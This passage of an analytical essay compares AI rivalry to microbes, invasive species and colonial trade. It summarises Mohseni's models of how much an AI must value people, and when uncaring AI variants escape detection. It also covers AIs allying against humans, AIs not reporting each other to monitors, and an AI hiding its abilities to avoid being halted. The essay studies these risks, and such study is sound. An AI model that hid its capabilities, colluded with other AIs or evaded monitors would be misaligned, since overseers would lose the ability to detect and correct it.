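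Another objection is that anyone can modify an openly available model. Even if its developer selected for docility, later users may select for an ability to hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that these users are still breeders, even if their tastes differ. Dogs vary so much because their breeders wanted different things, so variety among users might make it less likely that all AIs would converge on selfishness. But just as dogs of every breed need food, AIs with different uses would all need electricity.

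The two sides also disagree about testing. Müller and colleagues argue that developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, acknowledges the risk but points out that farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But a farmer's mistake usually affected a herd or a crop, while a company may run a faulty AI in millions of places at once.

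Boudry also argues that today's AI systems have no drives of their own and will wait forever if nobody asks them to do anything. This argument eases worries about a plot against humanity more than worries about harmful by-products. Cyanobacteria poisoned other organisms without wanting to, and an AI system that people keep busy will use power whether or not it has desires.

Hendrycks would be right if the behaviour that helps an AI spread harms people who don't choose which AIs spread, or if the people who do choose can't detect the harm. Boudry and Friederich would be right if the people who choose can recognise harmful behaviour and lose something by allowing it. Both could be right about the same system. In the pricing experiments, for example, the models pursued their owners' profits as instructed, at buyers' expense.

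The distinction between breeding and ecosystems is hard to enforce without measurements, because regulators would need to know when an AI system is close to escaping its breeders. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore propose adding an assessment of "evolvability" to existing safety checks. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AIs, although he expects that some will eventually escape.

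### How long would being needed protect people?

The microbes that produced oxygen needed nothing from the microbes that the oxygen poisoned, but AI systems need people to make chips, run power stations and repair equipment. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how long that dependence would protect people from an AI that didn't care about them.

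The model divides one unit of resources, which stands for everything available, between people and AI. People get a share x and the AI gets 1 - x. If people get at least a certain minimum, enough to sustain the work that the AI relies on, the AI's output is

κ(1 - x)

where κ (kappa) is its output per unit of resources. Below that minimum, the AI produces only a fraction θ (theta) of this amount. An AI with θ = 0 can do nothing without people, and one with θ = 1 doesn't need them at all.

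If the AI took all the resources and worked without people, it would produce θκ. It therefore gains from giving people a share x of the resources only if κ(1 - x) is greater than θκ, which means that x must be less than 1 - θ. An AI that keeps 70 per cent of its output without people will give up at most 30 per cent of the resources. Because κ cancels out, a more powerful AI is no less willing to share unless its power also makes people less necessary.

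The next step is to find how much people need. Mohseni measures their payoff as

1 - e^(-sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 - e^(-1), or about 0.63. To match that with AI's help, they need sx = 1. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, a tenth of the resources is enough. Exchange can then leave people at least as well off as before only while θ is no higher than 0.9, and better off only while it is lower. This assumes that the minimum needed to sustain their work is no more than a tenth.

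Below that threshold, the outcome depends on who has the bargaining power, and rivalry among AIs can help people a great deal. Suppose the minimum is 5 per cent and people would lose half their earlier payoff if talks broke down. A single AI with all the bargaining power would offer only 5 per cent. If several AIs bid for people's help and only one can have it, they raise their offers until the winner gains nothing, at a share of 1 - θ.

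| Output AI keeps without people (θ) | People's payoff with one dominant AI | People's payoff with competing AIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 62% of the level before AI | 150% |
| 85% | 62% | 123% |
| 90% | 62% | 100% |
| 94% | 62% | 71% |

People who have something to sell are like the Native hunters who earned more when French and English traders competed for their furs. Competition made things worse for the beavers, which had nothing to sell. In Mohseni's model, people lose the hunters' advantage as θ approaches 1, however many AIs there are, because competition raises the price of human help but doesn't make AIs need it. People could lose that advantage sooner if the AIs are copies of one model or belong to one company, since the AIs might then bargain as a single party.

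Competition among people weakens their bargaining power with AI systems. If several groups can give an AI the same help, they will undercut each other until each receives only what it would get without a deal. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, could do well long after most people had lost their bargaining power.

People might also protect themselves by threatening to do damage. If γ (gamma) is the damage they could do as a fraction of the AI's full output, the most an uncaring AI would give up rises from 1 - θ to 1 - θ + γ. With θ at 0.95 and γ at 0.1, it would concede up to 15 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent people need. But if the AI became ten times as productive while the damage people could do stayed the same, γ would fall to 0.01 and the limit would fall to 6 per cent.

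### How much would an AI have to care?

When people have no leverage left, they depend on how much the AI values their welfare. Mohseni gives the AI's own output a weight of 1 - α and people's payoff a weight of α (alpha), so α measures alignment. If the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, people end up better off than before AI only if α is greater than

κ / (κ + s/e)

With s at 10, the required α is about 0.73 when κ is 10, 0.96 when it is 100 and 0.996 when it is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but α rises towards 1 as κ grows whatever the units. It rises because a more capable AI gives up more of its own output for each unit of resources it leaves to people.

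This conclusion assumes that the AI can always use more resources to pursue its goal, and that κ grows faster than s. If AI made resources more useful to people as quickly as it made them more useful to itself, α could stay at 0.73. Mohseni accepts this but argues that technology can only reduce the land, food and energy people need up to a point.

Economic growth would make people cheap to support, but an AI that didn't care about them would still have no reason to do so. Similarly, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though the country was far richer by then. The single-celled protist *Monocercomonoides* even lost its mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

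An independent AI might leave people alone. Mohseni agrees that they would then be no worse off, but they would no longer benefit from the AI, and they would be safe only if it didn't want anything they had. It could harm people without violence by outbidding them for land and power. Laws might prevent that, but someone would have to enforce them against the AI. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

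The model's least certain assumption is that AI will come to need people less and less. If new tasks for people kept appearing, or if robots never became able to run the whole supply chain for computing, exchange could protect people indefinitely. Mohseni recommends monitoring both what AI can do and how much of the labour, chips and power it uses still depends on people. A highly capable AI may still depend on people; for example, one that can prove a difficult theorem may need someone to replace a failed cooling pump.

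### What happens to the AIs that care

Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute to the economy. One devotes itself to its citizens' comfort, while the other spends less on people and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology. The second grows more powerful and may eventually take over the first.

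The speed of this process matters because governments need time to react. Suppose the countries start at the same size. The generous one gives people a tenth of its resources and so grows by 9 per cent a year, while the other spends nothing on people and grows by 10 per cent. The other will be about 1.6 times as large after 50 years and 2.5 times as large after a century. Governments would have time to react to that, but they would have much less if AI systems expanded several times a year.

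Mohseni's version allows for punishment. Variants of AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant leaves people a share x_a, and an uncaring one leaves nothing but may get caught. If q is the chance of detection and σ (sigma) is the fraction of resources it then loses, uncaring variants can invade a caring population when

σq < x_a

Suppose caring variants leave 10 per cent of their resources to people. If monitors detect half of the uncaring variants and take 30 per cent of their resources, the uncaring variants' expected loss is 15 per cent, and the caring variants outcompete them. If the detection rate drops to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 9 per cent, and the uncaring variants spread.

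Using AIs as monitors adds a tipping point if uncaring AIs don't report each other. In the first example, detection gets less likely as uncaring variants become more common, so they die out below a third of the population and take over above it. The little fire ants in Guangdong crossed a similar threshold once they outnumbered their opponents.

A sanction in this model can be any loss, including a developer's decision to retire a model or a customer's decision to stop using it. Domestication is therefore a heavy sanction, and Hendrycks disagrees with Boudry and Friederich partly over whether it outweighs what an AI loses by caring for people. The formula gives some reason for hope, because if people needed only 1 per cent of resources to live well, an expected loss slightly above 1 per cent would be enough to keep uncaring variants from spreading. But if an AI knew its developers would halt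 any highly capable system, it would have a reason to hide its abilities even if it was well aligned, which could make monitoring harder.

### What usually happens when species meet?

A more hopeful argument starts from the fact that one species rarely destroys another. Many species with conflicting interests help each other, as people and bees do. Others avoid each other. People and jellyfish can harm each other, but it is usually easier for a swimmer to move away than to fight them. Most species have nothing to do with each other, and people ignore most plankton. On this view, AI systems and people will probably settle into one of these patterns too. Greater intelligence would make it easier to kill, but also easier to cooperate or keep out of the way, so it gives no obvious reason to expect more killing.

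However, we mostly see the lasting relationships between species. A count of the species around us leaves out those that have disappeared, such as many of Lake Victoria's cichlids and most of Guam's forest birds.

These examples show that a system with many members can lose some of them, but they are poor evidence about rivalry. Guam lost its birds mainly to a single predator, not to rivals, and Lake Victoria's case is similar. A failed company was itself a competitor, so it is weak evidence about bystanders. The beavers around Fort Albany are a better example because rival buyers competed for their pelts.

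Another problem with the hopeful argument is that it depends on which cases we count. In almost no pair of species on Earth has one destroyed the other, because most pairs never meet. But about two-thirds of the genera of large land animals died out during the period when modern humans spread around the world, though climate caused some of the losses. These genera are a much smaller group than all pairs of species, but they are more relevant to an AI that spreads through the places where people live and uses the same resources.

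Indifference can be harmless or deadly to the weaker species. Human indifference is harmless to plankton in most of the sea, but many rainforest species have died out because people who had nothing against them wanted the land. By-products cause harm in the same way, without hostility. So even if we could estimate how often species are indifferent to each other, we wouldn't know how often the weaker one is safe.

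Boudry makes the narrower claim that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey, partly because they would starve if they did. That reason offers little reassurance about an AI that doesn't need people. Boudry names the large mammals of the ice age as an exception, but suggests that people are better placed than they were because any feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones on our side.

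### Bargains between AI systems

Unlike microbes, AI systems might be able to make treaties. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could unite against people without being loyal to each other. It compares humanity to a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations both want. A clever member of the tribe offers to help each nation against the other. But the nations' envoys understand each other better than they understand the tribe, and they meet each other more often. Each meeting gives them another chance to make an offer that beats the tribe's, and the nations eventually divide the land between themselves.

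AIs that could inspect each other's code might build a successor whose goals were a weighted average of their own, check that it had those goals, and give it all their resources. People couldn't join such an agreement on equal terms, because nobody knows how to write human values in a form that the parties could check.

One reader objected in the comments that real colonisers mostly raced and fought each other, and that some peoples did better than others partly because of which side they chose. The reader thought this was likely one reason the Cherokee fared better than the Pequot. The objection fairly corrects the story of cooperating colonisers, but the reader didn't claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off. The history of those peoples suggests that rivals don't have to unite to leave the people between them worse off.

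Another reader doubted that the AIs would get the chance to conspire. A company can run an AI so that it keeps no memory between requests, which makes a long negotiation difficult. This protection depends on companies doing without AI agents that have memory, but they will often want such agents for long projects.

An agreement between AIs that isn't directed against people could still harm them by ending a wasteful fight. In the example of the woodcutting armies, a single army cuts down 1 unit of forest. Two armies that each waste 60 per cent of their effort on fighting cut down only 0.8 units between them, but they cut 2 if they make peace. AIs that stopped sabotaging each other's power stations could likewise build more of them. But a war between AIs might do people more direct harm than the extra power stations would.

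Bargaining could also spare people, as the fur-seal treaty spared seals once all four governments had more to gain from live seals. Unlike seals, people can take part in the talks, but their position may weaken over time. In one of Mohseni's models, people can halt the development of more capable AI and keep their present deal. If they expect a worse deal later, they will halt development, even when continuing could have left both sides better off. A binding promise from the AI about its future share would solve the problem. People are most likely to get a promise that works while they can still halt development.

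Rivals that make agreements with each other can also take away the choices that make competition useful. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, users benefit because each provider has to win them over. If providers divided the users among themselves, they would have much less need to win them over.

### Could some AI systems defend people?

Boudry expects docile AIs to hunt feral ones, much as antivirus companies have contained computer viruses for decades without eliminating them. An AI that did this would protect people by attacking what harms them, as otters do for kelp. Unlike otters, it could do so on purpose and move to wherever the threat was greatest.

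The defenders would also have to keep up with their opponents. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to eradicate evolving AIs will favour those best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race in which neither side wins permanently, unless one AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to respond.

Several defenders face a problem that a single one wouldn't. If each AI cares somewhat about people, each benefits when another supports them, and would rather keep its own resources. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives only after every AI that cares more has given everything it has. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the most generous then fall behind. One well-aligned AI among several indifferent ones is therefore not enough to keep people better off than they were before AI, unless something also penalises the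 others.

A defender's computer that searches for intruders needs electricity and cooling, just as the intruder's computer does. If each side keeps expanding to match the other, people could be safe from attack but pay more for power and water. The defenders would then be preventing one harm while adding to another, so we would have to compare the two before calling the contest good for people.

### The three cases compared

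The five features used earlier to set out the analogy can also show where each ecological case resembles AI and where it doesn't.

| Feature | Oxygen-producing microbes | Invasive species | Human groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals | Weak match: they can't plan or bargain | Partial match: they can adapt but not make agreements | Strong match: they plan, trade and make treaties |
| What they contest | Partial match: light and nutrients, but no customers | Partial match: food and space, but no customers | Strong match: land, trade and power |
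| Shared effect | Strong match if AI harms people through waste | Strong match if AI uses up what people need | Strong match if AI takes resources deliberately |
| Bystander's needs | Weak match: many anaerobes had refuges in mud and deep water | Strong match: natives share food and space with the invaders | Partial match: hunted animals shared the land, but people wanted their bodies |
| What could stop it | Weak match: minerals and rival microbes | Partial match: predators, or people who remove the invaders | Strong match: quotas, property rights and treaties |

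The microbes are useful mainly because they show that a by-product can transform a planet without anyone intending it. They are a poor guide to how long AI's effects would take or whether anything would restrain them. The rival microbes also pushed in different directions, since the iron users held back the rise of oxygen.

Invasive mussels and ants are a better guide to what might happen if AI systems no longer needed people or answered to them. Native species had nothing to offer the invaders and no way to negotiate. The success of quagga mussels also made one harm worse and eased another, leaving less plankton but giving native mussels some relief. We should expect rivalry among AIs to have mixed effects too, and forecasting "harm to humanity" as a single quantity could obscure them.

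Human groups are the closest match for AI systems when rivals can plan ahead, and their history shows that planning ahead can lead a group either to conserve a resource or to destroy it. The Hudson's Bay Company protected beavers where it expected to keep the land and tried to exterminate them on the Snake River, where it didn't. An AI company or country that expects to lose its lead might likewise take what it can. One that feels secure has more reason to preserve what it will need later, although that may not include people.

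The largest difference from the three cases is that people built the rival AI systems, own them and can still decide whether to make more. This favours people for as long as they keep that control. The mussels in the Great Lakes illustrate the danger of acting too late. Before they arrived, inspecting or treating ships' ballast water might have kept them out. Now they store so much of the lakes' phosphorus that even killing them all at once would cause new damage.
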